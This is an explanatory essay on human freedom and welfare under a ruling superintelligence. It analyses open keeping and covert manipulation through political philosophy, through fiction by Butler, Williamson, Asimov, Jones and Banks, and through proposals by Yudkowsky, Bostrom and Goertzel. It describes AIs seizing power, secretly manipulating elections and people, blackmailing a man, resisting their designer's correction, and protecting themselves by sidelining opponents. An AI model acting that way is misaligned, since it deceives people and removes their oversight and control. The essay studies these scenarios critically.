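# Human freedom and welfare under a ruling superintelligence: scenarios of open keeping and of secret manipulation

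## What freedom, welfare and privacy mean when a machine rules

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have long asked what would happen to people if such a machine took power over the world. In some of the scenarios where people survive, the machine keeps them openly, much as people keep pets or zoo animals. In others, it secretly steers them while they believe that they run their own lives. Whether such a life would be tolerable, or even good, depends partly on what freedom and welfare are, which philosophers debated long before anyone asked about machines.

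Two invented cases lie near opposite ends of the range. In the first, the reserve, fifty thousand people live on a large island with good houses, good doctors and no need to work. They know that a machine rules the planet, that it fixed the island's borders and the size of its population, and that nobody may leave. On the island they marry, quarrel, write plays and elect a council that looks after the roads. The reserve is an example of curated preservation, in which an AI keeps humans alive in numbers and conditions that it selects, and the humans know this.

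The other case looks like an ordinary democracy. The country holds elections every four years, its newspapers attack the government, and people change jobs and move house as they like. But a machine that no citizen has heard of decides every result in advance, by choosing which news reaches which voter, which candidate falls out with a donor and which bill fails in committee. This arranged democracy is an example of covert manipulation, in which an AI shapes what people believe, want or choose without their knowing it.

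### Why people could not take power back

Both scenarios assume a ruler that no rival can overrule. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom noted that the machine's presence might be almost undetectable in daily life.

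People under a bad singleton would have no outside help, because there would be no other states. Today, when a state goes wrong, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reformers at home. Bostrom added that a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop challenges from within.

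*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out how supporters of the idea think a machine could get so far ahead. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress no longer depends on human researchers. The leader then pulls further ahead, because a better system also improves faster. It uses this lead to develop weapons and cyberattacks that could easily disarm every rival, which is called a decisive strategic advantage. Some who accept this reasoning expect the system's makers to keep control of it, so that a state or a company becomes dominant. Others expect the makers to lose control and think that nobody could then regain it.

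Law would be a weak defence against a ruling superintelligence. Licensing, liability and sanctions work only where somebody can enforce them, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the possibility that a superintelligence would foresee and neutralise each attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into compliance. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) attributes the problem to the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence. People can keep an unelected body in check today because they are capable enough to monitor it, contest its decisions and override them. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses the same gap to define a superintelligent economy as one in which at least one AI has abilities well beyond what the governing institutions can verify and respond to.

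Each of these steps is uncertain and needs its own evidence. Amadori and colleagues also describe a school of thought in which AI takes over much human work but never enables one actor to prevail over all others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing decisions to machines does not by itself mean losing control, since people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Most scenarios of machine rule skip this dispute and begin after the machine has taken control.

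Many researchers who think that a superintelligence would escape control expect human extinction rather than a reserve or an arranged democracy. AI researchers at large consider extinction less likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys reports that in 2023 the median respondent, among thousands, gave a 5% chance to extinction or something like it, and 10% under one wording of the question. That is a low probability, but a far higher risk than anyone would accept from an aircraft. When researchers described their worries in their own words, more immediate and more social concerns came up more often than extinction, according to the coder who read thousands of these answers for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Whether a machine would have any reason to keep people alive is a separate dispute.

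### Three ideas of freedom

In a 1958 essay, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, control over one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who has plenty of negative liberty but little positive liberty. Nobody blocks the road or tells the driver where to turn, but an unwanted addiction has the driver rushing to a tobacconist and missing an important train as a result.

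Citizens of the arranged democracy have more negative liberty than the islanders, but their advantage is smaller than it seems. They may travel, publish and stand for office, while the islanders are confined by a border. But defenders of negative liberty generally count every act a person might want to perform, including those the person has no wish to perform now. Some also count combinations of acts and the likelihood that somebody would interfere. Citizens can vote for an outsider, but if the machine prefers someone else, they cannot both vote for the outsider and have the votes decide the election, even if nobody ever discovers this restriction.

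Autonomy, or self-government, gives a different ranking. It is the ability of a person or a people to form their own aims and act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) says that an individual's autonomy requires competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the person's desires are in some sense their own. Freedom in the ordinary sense is about whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy is also about where those desires came from.

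The islanders keep a fair amount of autonomy, because they know their situation and their attitude to the machine is their own, whether they hate it or feel grateful to it. The citizens' autonomy depends largely on the machine's methods. If it only falsifies the vote count, their opinions remain their own but have no effect. If it manipulates their opinions, it takes away their autonomy as well.

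Introspection would not help citizens find out whether their views were their own. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential account, people are autonomous when they examine their desires and endorse them. Critics reply that manipulation can taint the endorsement as easily as the desire, so a citizen who asked "are these really my views?" might sincerely answer yes and be wrong. John Christman instead considers whether the person formed the desire free of deceit and indoctrination, and after weighing other reasonable options that were really available. An islander who had come to love the island would fail one part of this test because leaving was never possible, while a citizen whose patriotism the machine had planted would fail nearly all of it.

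Berlin distrusted positive liberty because tyrants could use it to justify coercion. They could claim that each person has a higher, rational self and a lower, impulsive one, that some people know better than others what the higher self wants, and that those who know better liberate the rest by forcing them to obey. A superintelligence could make this claim unusually credibly, since it might really know more about people's interests than they do. Christman's test doesn't support the claim, because it depends on how people came by their desires, not on whether those desires are wise.

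The citizens have more negative liberty and the islanders more personal autonomy, but the two groups are equally free in the sense that political philosophers call republican. The central term of republican freedom is domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's three conditions, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never raises a hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds a slave who learns to read the master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. If freedom were only non-interference, this slave would be growing freer, which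 republicans find absurd. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

The islanders and the citizens both live under a master in this sense. The machine could halve the island's rations or cancel the next election result, and nobody could hold it accountable. Philosophers still dispute how well Pettit's theory fits a ruler of this kind.

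### Feeling free, and ruling together

Perceived freedom is how free people believe and feel they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this can differ from how free they actually are. If being free meant that nobody stopped you from doing what you want, you could become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Some theorists of positive liberty accept that conclusion, but most people do not, especially when someone else has removed the desires by brainwashing. In the arranged democracy, perceived freedom is high, but an observer can learn almost nothing from it about how free the citizens are. Islanders might report less freedom than the citizens while having a truer picture of their own lives, so a survey of how free people feel could rank the two societies in the wrong order.

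Secret manipulation also undermines consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that manipulation is commonly thought to make consent invalid. The citizens vote, obey the law and rarely complain, which in an ordinary country might count as some kind of agreement to how it is run, so manipulation would put that agreement in doubt. Philosophers agree far less about which influences are manipulative. They divide most visibly over "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, so a machine that only ever nudged would be a hard case.

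A people can lose its freedom while its members keep most of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony whose distant imperial rulers hardly bother to govern it. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire had. Each colonist now faces more interference than before, yet most people would say the nation has become freer. Members of a self-governing people can also lose their freedom, as when the majority oppresses a minority that has the vote.

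Disempowerment is humanity's collective loss of effective influence over its own future. Sienicki and Sienicki call it permanent when no realistic means of restoring that influence remains, and they stress that humanity could still survive and prosper materially. The island council can mend the roads and the citizens can choose their careers, but neither group has any say in what the world will be like in a thousand years.

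### Three theories of welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Hedonists hold that it consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right, the arranged democracy could be close to ideal, and its secrecy would not harm the citizens for as long as it held. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and unaware of it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not merely seem to do them. Hedonists can answer that people who care about real activities tend to get more pleasure out of life, so hedonism itself explains the intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the example. The example also fits the arranged democracy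 only partly, because the machine stages the politics, while the citizens' friends and the novels they write are real.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A citizen who wants a share in choosing the government does not get it, and is worse off for that without ever learning why. A machine able to shape desires could get around this by making people want whatever it already supplies. Derek Parfit's example of a drug shows the problem with this. The drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, and it is free and always available. Becoming addicted would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life without making the life any better. Desire theorists have responded by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or by asking what people would want if they knew all the facts.

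The appeal to full information addresses another case, in which an orphan raised in a monastery chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life outside as a cook or a gardener would be like. Children born in the reserve would be in much the same position. The arranged democracy has a deeper problem with full information, because it works only while its citizens don't know that a superintelligence is arranging it.

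Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people apart from pleasure and satisfied desire. Knowledge and friendship are commonly listed, and some philosophers add autonomy. If autonomy belongs on the list, losing it makes a life go worse even when the person never notices. *Post-AGI Economies* gives a strong version of this idea in economic terms. It counts an outcome as optimal only if nobody could gain without somebody else losing, taking into account autonomy rights as well as goods. It calls an autonomy right non-fungible when no change in a person's goods could replace or compensate for what the right adds to their welfare. If the right to leave were non-fungible, no improvement in the island's houses would make up for the closed harbour. This is a definition, though, and whether anyone's autonomy meets it is an open question.

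Critics call list theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. One compromise is that the goods on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. On that view, an islander who never cared about politics has lost rather little. No theory of welfare settles what a ruler may do, since someone could believe that people would live better under a machine's guidance and still think it has no right to guide them.

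### Privacy, and five questions to ask

A machine that means to arrange every election has to know what voters are about to think, so the arranged democracy needs much closer surveillance than an island with a guarded shore. People also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Hamilton describes someone who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not give away the surprise. The tracking changes what the shopper does, even though nobody has interfered. Islanders who knew of cameras in their homes would hold back in the same way. Citizens of the arranged democracy would not know they were being watched, so they would carry on as normal and the machine would learn more from them.

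A scenario can be generous in one respect and harsh in another, so it helps to ask about each separately.

1. Do people know who rules them? Without that knowledge they can neither consent nor object.
2. What may they choose? The answer should cover private life, such as where to live and whom to marry, and also law and the direction of society.
3. Can they contest a decision or undo it? A right to complain is worth little here unless people could reverse the decision against the ruler's wishes.
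4. How closely does the ruler watch them, and are they aware of it?
5. How well do they live? A scenario that promises happiness may mean pleasant feelings, satisfied wants or a life that includes running one's own affairs, and a machine could supply the pleasant feelings while withholding the rest.

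## Early stories and remarks, 1863 to 1988

Stories about machines openly keeping people or secretly steering them are older than artificial intelligence research, which got its name in the mid-1950s. Nearly all the early examples are fiction or offhand remarks, so they are not evidence of what a superintelligence would do. But some contain arguments that later writers have repeated, often without knowing where they came from.

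### Butler's domestic animals

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer. Butler applied the ideas of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He wrote that the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that usefulness to people decided which machines survived, as natural selection did among animals. Engines were also gaining the power to regulate themselves, which he thought would one day serve them as intellect had served people. He predicted that over the ages people would become the inferior race, and would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

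Butler predicts in his letter that humans would live comfortably under the machines. People mostly treat their animals kindly and give them what experience shows to be good for them, so he thinks humans would probably live better as the machines' domestic animals than they do in their present wild state. He expects the machines to be kind because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them and to turn their remains into new machines. If humanity died out, he argues, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every animal in the country died and all foreign trade stopped.

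This reasoning has two weak points, and Butler comes close to admitting both in the letter. First, those who need a creature may still treat it badly. People need sheep and eat them, and Butler had to maintain that meat-eating had made animals happier on the whole. Second, the need might end. Butler wrote that machines depend on people only until they can reproduce by themselves, which he thought remote but possible, since people would be eager to help. The horse turned out to be a poor example, because engines replaced most working horses in the following century.

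Butler ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He adds that if readers think this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

Butler enlarged the letter for another paper in 1865 and returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator visits a hidden country that wrecked most of its machinery centuries ago, after a learned treatise warned against it. The civil war that followed is said to have killed half the population. In the treatise, the author's opponents argue that people would be comfortable under the machines. They expect the machines to rule strictly, but they think most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. They also expect the change to come so slowly that nobody's pride will suffer. The author finds such a future dishonourable, but hardly disputes that people would be comfortable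 in it.

The treatise also contains an argument that would make secret control seem harmless. A train driver seems free, unlike the engine, because he can stop whenever he likes. In practice he stops only at stations or for obstructions, and he drives only because the job gives him food and warmth. Unseen influences determine what he wants to do. If that made the driver unfree, nobody would have been free, and a machine that secretly shaped people's wishes would take nothing from them. Tests of autonomy such as John Christman's avoid this conclusion because they treat deceit and indoctrination differently from ordinary causes such as hunger.

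### Williamson's perfect servants

Butler's machines look after people because they need them. In a story in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, Jack Williamson imagined machines that need nothing from people and exist only to look after them. Wikiwand's *With Folded Hands* reports that the Second World War and the atomic bombings of Japan influenced the story, and that Williamson feared well-meant inventions might end in disaster. Its robots, the humanoids, are controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

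The humanoids take over a town called Two Rivers by offering a better product. They open a shop, send a robot to every home on free trial, and ask each household to sign over its property in return for permanent service. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, refuses to sign. His bank then stops lending to him, a salesman quits because his humanoid has told him he need not work, and his wife accepts the trial and loves it. Soon humanoids stand behind the counter at the bank and assist the judges who hear his bankruptcy. They rebuild his house with doors that only they can open. When he complains that he has to call a humanoid to get into his own bathroom, it tells him that people have no need to open doors.

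Underhill learns what comes next from Sledge, the humanoids' inventor, who is hiding from them in the room above the garage. In the text that Moskowitz reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*, Sledge describes worlds where the service is complete. The humanoids forbid most active sports, and they forbid science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They ration alcohol, supervise sex and keep anything lethal out of reach. The people, whom Sledge calls "pampered prisoners", may play cards or walk in the park, always with a humanoid watching.

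The humanoids treat people who remain unhappy with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. One man crossed burning lava fields to shoot Sledge and set humanity free. After the humanoids operated on his brain, he lay in bed with a silly grin, remembered nothing of the attempt and whispered that he liked them.

The Prime Directive includes a duty to obey, but the duty to guard overrides it. Sledge once tried to rewrite the Directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose. He failed because he had designed the central brain to resist human meddling and had been so sure of the humanoids' purpose that he left no way to correct it. He had also given himself a personal immunity from interference, but the humanoids ignored it as soon as he reached for the controls.

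At the end of the story Sledge's last weapon fails, and the humanoids operate on him as well. Underhill finds him cheerful and unaware that he built the humanoids. On the drive home Underhill, afraid of the same operation, assures his humanoid chauffeur that he too is perfectly happy.

Everyone in the story knows who rules, and nobody lacks food, shelter or medical care. But reports of happiness are worthless, because surgery has made some people content and others are pretending. The story is also a hard case for hedonists, who would have to say that Underhill should stop pretending and have the operation if it worked. Stoddard calls this "benevolence" a tyranny in the title of an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*. Williamson later softened the outlook, and Kirkus Reviews finds the novel that followed, *The Humanoids*, more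 hopeful than the original.

### Asimov's deliberate errors

Isaac Asimov's robots follow much the same rule. The First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Obedience comes second and self-preservation third. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* argues that Williamson's shorter directive makes the same basic points. Yet in "The Evitable Conflict", which Inventaire dates to June 1950, the rule leads to a world where people run their own daily lives and don't know that anyone is steering them.

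The story is set in 2052, when four giant computers, the Machines, plan the economy, one for each region of the Earth. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines' economic role is public, and people follow their advice because it works. Deseret News (2026) introduces the plot by saying that the Machines are "starting to glitch", and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has the same impression at first. A steel company has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a Mexican canal is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is behind, and a food plant in China has laid off workers.

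Byerley works through the possible causes. The Machines' director of research tells him that they cannot be faulty, and that no human could check them anyway, because engineers developed them over ten rounds, each time using one artificial brain to design a more complicated one. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the surplus steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." No one can have fed it false figures either, because a Machine rejects any number that clashes with the rest of its data. A saboteur would have to invent a whole consistent set of falsehoods, subtle enough to escape detection.

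The remaining explanation is that people are disobeying the Machines. Byerley discovers that people behind several of the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, whose members include factory heads and company directors who resent taking orders from a computer. He concludes that they are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and to make every applicant for an executive post swear that they do not belong to it.

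The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that he has it backwards. Disobedience cannot upset the Machines' plans, because each act of disobedience becomes data for the next decision. If a Machine wants a factory to make 100 tons of steel and has learned that the manager always adds a tenth, it can order 91 tons. Calvin concludes that the Machines must intend the failures. She reasons that they apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, that economic disruption would harm humanity most, and that the destruction of the Machines would be its most likely cause. So they are protecting themselves, for humanity's sake, by moving their enemies out of positions of power.

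They do it gently, and nobody starves or goes to prison. One member of the Society ran an iodine plant. The Machine approved a more efficient rival in the same city without warning him, so his plant went under and he now works for the rival with less pay and responsibility. The canal's chief engineer lost his post over a miscalculation, and the mining company is selling out to local owners. Calvin explains that the Machines keep this secret because the truth might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, which the Machines must not do. She takes the odd answer about the steel to mean that the Machine would not explain, whereas the director of research had suspected that it could not.

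Her theory and Byerley's explain almost the same facts, and Calvin admits that hers is a guess. The best clue is the canal engineer, who insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. If Byerley is right, the engineer had disobeyed the Machine on purpose and was lying about it, but if Calvin is right, he was telling the truth and lost his career because everyone trusted the Machine more than him. So manipulation by a trusted system could go undetected even when its victims notice something wrong and complain.

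Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war. Unlike a drought, however, the Machines would adapt to get round every attempt to resist them. Calvin's comparison also assumes that the Machines know where people would be best off. She suggests that they might be moving humanity towards a farming society, total urbanisation or a rigid caste system, preferably without telling people, who would fight the change. In that case nobody could check by their own standards whether life was getting better.

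People in this world trade, travel and campaign against the Machines, and they live well. They are free in nearly everything except deciding whether the Machines should rule. The setting closely anticipates what the physicist Max Tegmark later called a protector god, a hidden AI that raises human happiness while people feel in control. The story may have a second hidden ruler, since Calvin believes that Byerley is a robot passing as a man, although she can never prove it.

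The two stories turn out differently largely because "harm" means different things in them. The humanoids guard each person from every danger, so they have to watch everyone all the time and can leave people very little to do. The Machines guard humanity as a whole, which lets them leave most people alone but also sacrifice somebody's career for the general good. They also have a reason to lie, because they count wounded pride as a harm.

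### Colossus, pets and dogs

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives an impregnable computer control of its nuclear weapons to keep human error from starting or losing a war. Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, and the two link up. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles to force them to restore it. Colossus then rules openly, by threat.

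People in the novel know that Colossus rules them. They may go on with ordinary life as long as they obey, and Colossus promises them an end to war and want. Its chief designer, Charles Forbin, lives under constant surveillance and gets some private hours only by convincing the machine that he needs them for a love affair. He uses them to plot against it, but the plot fails. Asimov's rebels, by contrast, are free to meet and hold an annual conference in New York, but this does not help them.

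The 1970 film of the book adds a argument in which Colossus tells the world that people will lose only their pride, and that being dominated by a machine is less bad for them than being dominated by one another. Forbin rejects the offer, although the record of human rulers gives the machine's argument some support. Asimov's Machines keep their power secret to spare people the same loss of pride.

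Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made the remark about pets in the same year. *Life* magazine printed it on 20 November 1970, in Brad Darrach's article about a robot called Shakey. Minsky said that once computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He later complained that the article had misquoted him on how soon machines would match human intelligence, so the wording of this remark may not be exact either. Unlike Butler, he gave no reason why the machines would keep anyone. He also didn't say how they would treat the people they kept. Owners commonly decide where a pet lives, whether it breeds and when a vet puts it down, and a philosopher later used the remark to argue that even kindly kept humans would be unfree.

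TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* reports that Shannon, who founded information theory, told *Omni* magazine in a 1987 interview that he imagined a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans." He added, "I'm rooting for the machines." TechRadar interprets the comparison as one of companionship and mutual respect. That is a generous reading, since Shannon said he favored the machines but did not say how humans would fare. Butler had used the same image in 1863, as part of an argument that Shannon did not repeat.

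### Banks's player

Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) is set in the Culture, a spacefaring society with no money, hardly any laws and no shortage of anything. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and habitats, and the citizens know this and are mostly glad of it. Few fictional people living under machines have more freedom or comfort. Citizens can live almost anywhere, change their bodies and leave the Culture if they like.

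The hero, Gurgeh, is a celebrated player of board games who has grown bored. A small, resentful robot, apparently an outcast, tempts him to cheat in a match, records him doing so, and threatens to expose him unless he helps it get its old job back. Gurgeh therefore accepts an offer he might otherwise have turned down and travels to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that chooses its emperor through an extremely complicated game. He thinks he is there as a guest competitor. He keeps winning and eventually faces the emperor, in a match that ends with the emperor's death and the empire's collapse.

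Another robot, his companion on the journey, then tells him what the match was for. The robot had told the emperor beforehand that the Culture would invade if Gurgeh won and stay away if he lost. The Minds had sent Gurgeh to bring down a government, and everyone who mattered knew the stakes except him. On the last page the reader learns, though Gurgeh never does, that his companion was also the robot that blackmailed him into going, and that the blackmail was part of the plan.

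Gurgeh agrees to the journey, but his consent means little because the people who ask for it have secretly arranged the pressure on him. He comes home shaken but largely unharmed, and the empire's victims are rid of a vicious ruler. The manipulation is on a far smaller scale than in Asimov's story, since it targets one man for one purpose in a society that otherwise leaves him alone. But Gurgeh has no way to detect it, and the Culture's other citizens cannot know how often the Minds do the same to them.

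## Plans for a benevolent machine ruler, 2004 to 2015

Williamson and Asimov imagined what would happen if powerful machines obeyed a simple rule about protecting people. In the early 2000s, a few writers began to treat the choice of rule as a design problem, since someone would have to decide what an AI should do about human freedom before it held supreme power. Nobody has built the rulers they proposed, so the plans are mainly useful as arguments about which instructions would leave people free.

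### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued against giving an AI a short list of moral laws like Asimov's. He pointed out that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, most of which a list of ten principles would leave out. Even an AI that followed the list faithfully might therefore keep people from harm by taking away their liberty, as the humanoids do in "With Folded Hands". He thought this outcome unlikely, because people careless enough to write such a list would probably get the engineering wrong too, and their AI would kill everyone.

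His alternative starts with a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's decision. Fred's volition is for B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower or secretly move the diamond into A. Any of these could get Fred the diamond, but if the helper moves it, Fred will still think he guessed right.

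Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everybody at once. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. The AI should also be readier to prevent things than to promote them. For example, it might predict that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake.

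Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting program. If humanity's predicted wish was for a different arrangement, the AI would replace itself with that arrangement or shut down. He also expected ordinary voting to take over once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. He therefore held that humanity would never be handing its destiny to an outside god.

The plan nevertheless lets the AI overrule people. Yudkowsky wrote that if a person has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the matter is settled, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling. He thought different precautions should apply to an AI. It would change the rules if people objected, and would change them in advance if it predicted an objection.

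Overriding a person's stated wishes in the name of their deeper ones is easy to accept in some cases. Fred wants to murder Steve because he hates him, though he tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by the idea. It is harder to accept for a devout woman whose faith, the AI predicts, would not survive another fifty years of learning. She might sincerely protest against a change made in the name of her own deeper wishes. Berlin's worry about rulers who claim to speak for a higher self applies to her, and she could not test the AI's prediction without living through the fifty years.

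LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the plan: it would be extremely hard to carry out, and human values might not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost immediately and decided he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a nice place to live.

### Help that leaves people something to do

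An AI that understood everyone's wishes perfectly might still harm people by fulfilling them. Yudkowsky took up this problem in a series of essays on fun theory, which asks what kind of future would be worth living in. His *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways that help from a much stronger agent can do damage. Such help can cut the link between people's choices and what happens to them. It can also seem so reliable that people stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do.

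In the main example, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, and gives you $250. If it had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million, even though you seem to have done 99.975% of the work. A different AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn whatever you can on top.

| | You work and earn $999,750 | You do nothing |
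|---|---|---|
| The AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | You have $1,000,000 | You have $1,000,000 |
| The AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 | You have $1,999,750 | You have $1,000,000 |

The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, yet it leaves you more in control, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. Voters in the arranged democracy are like the person who gets the top-up, because their choices don't change the result.

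The essay admits that this has an odd consequence. If the AI had chosen the flat gift because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, you would again have had no influence on the total, even though you would have done the same work and received the same money. How free you are would then depend on how the AI reached its decision, which you could not observe. In the comments, one reader suggested a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, and whether the difference in outcome would have matched the difference in effort. The person being helped still could not carry out this test alone.

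Yudkowsky considered letting the AI lie about its help so that people would keep trying. He thought a superintelligence might succeed in deceiving them, but he rejected the idea because people can care about more than their own states of mind. "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do," he wrote. A designer who accepts this preference has a reason to rule out secret control even if it would make people happier.

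He proposed that the AI should improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to learn and use. For example, people don't pray for exceptions to gravity, because they know there are none. Engineers study it instead and build aeroplanes that fly. His 2004 essay had suggested something similar, and gave ageing as an example of an existing rule he would like changed.

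A commenter pointed out that the improvements people want are often simple to describe but complicated to apply. A rule that nobody dies in an accident, for example, would need something intelligent enough to tell accidents from everything else. People might then be living under a mind again, possibly a very alien one. A few fixed rules would probably leave people freer than detailed management would, but rules that guarantee more also take more judgement to apply.

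### What a single ruler could prevent

Universal rules need a power that can enforce them everywhere, which Bostrom called a singleton. His essay explains why somebody might want to create one, though it doesn't recommend doing so regardless of the consequences. A singleton could stop arms races, including races to build weapons that might end humanity. It could prevent a rush to colonise space that used up shared resources. It could also stop a small group from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's wealth.

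Bostrom's last example has more to do with personal freedom. Evolution might in time favour people or machines whose lives contain little that anyone values now, and a singleton could prevent this by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function for the population", that is, by influencing who leaves more descendants. A government could do that mildly, with tax breaks for parents, or brutally, by deciding who may have children. Bostrom does not say in the essay where the limit should lie.

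Bostrom's main worry is a bad singleton, which no outside state could correct. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. Those safeguards matter a great deal for freedom, but the definition of a singleton doesn't require them. A singleton with enough power to stop every dangerous laboratory could also use it to suppress all political opposition. Bostrom considers it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

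### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a temporary ruler. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) starts from the claim that technology keeps making it easier for small groups to cause enormous damage, while nobody can halt its progress or monitor all of it. He thought designing a vastly superhuman AI that stayed friendly was far beyond the science of the time, and called Yudkowsky's proposals extremely speculative. He argued that a less capable AI could keep the world safe in the meantime, as a nanny looks after children until they grow up.

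The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. Goertzel would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it had misunderstood its instructions, and it would have to give up control within 200 years.

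People under the Nanny could live long, comfortable lives and do most things except certain kinds of research, but they would have almost no privacy. The majority rule would protect them from widely hated policies, but it would do little for a minority whose way of life most people disliked. It also wouldn't require the Nanny to tell anyone its plans, since the Nanny would only have to predict what people would think if they knew.

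At its end date, Goertzel's Nanny hands the world to a more intelligent AI rather than returning it to human governments. He expected people to spend the two centuries working out what that AI should be like. If they failed, he suggested, they could launch the Nanny again. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a version designed to permanently hold off the Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human ability transforms the world.

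Goertzel answered many objections, some more convincingly than others. Critics feared that the builders would secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replied that an open, international project would make this less likely, and that the risk of suspicious rivals torturing them for a password would discourage the builders from creating one. He answered only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it. He agreed with critics that the plan was odious, but he thought government was odious too, and that people put up with it because the alternative was rule by armed gangs.

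That comparison leaves out the important fact that people can remove many governments but could not remove the Nanny. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a more technical objection, summarised in LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny would not give people more time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them before building it.

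### A happy population and a missing goal

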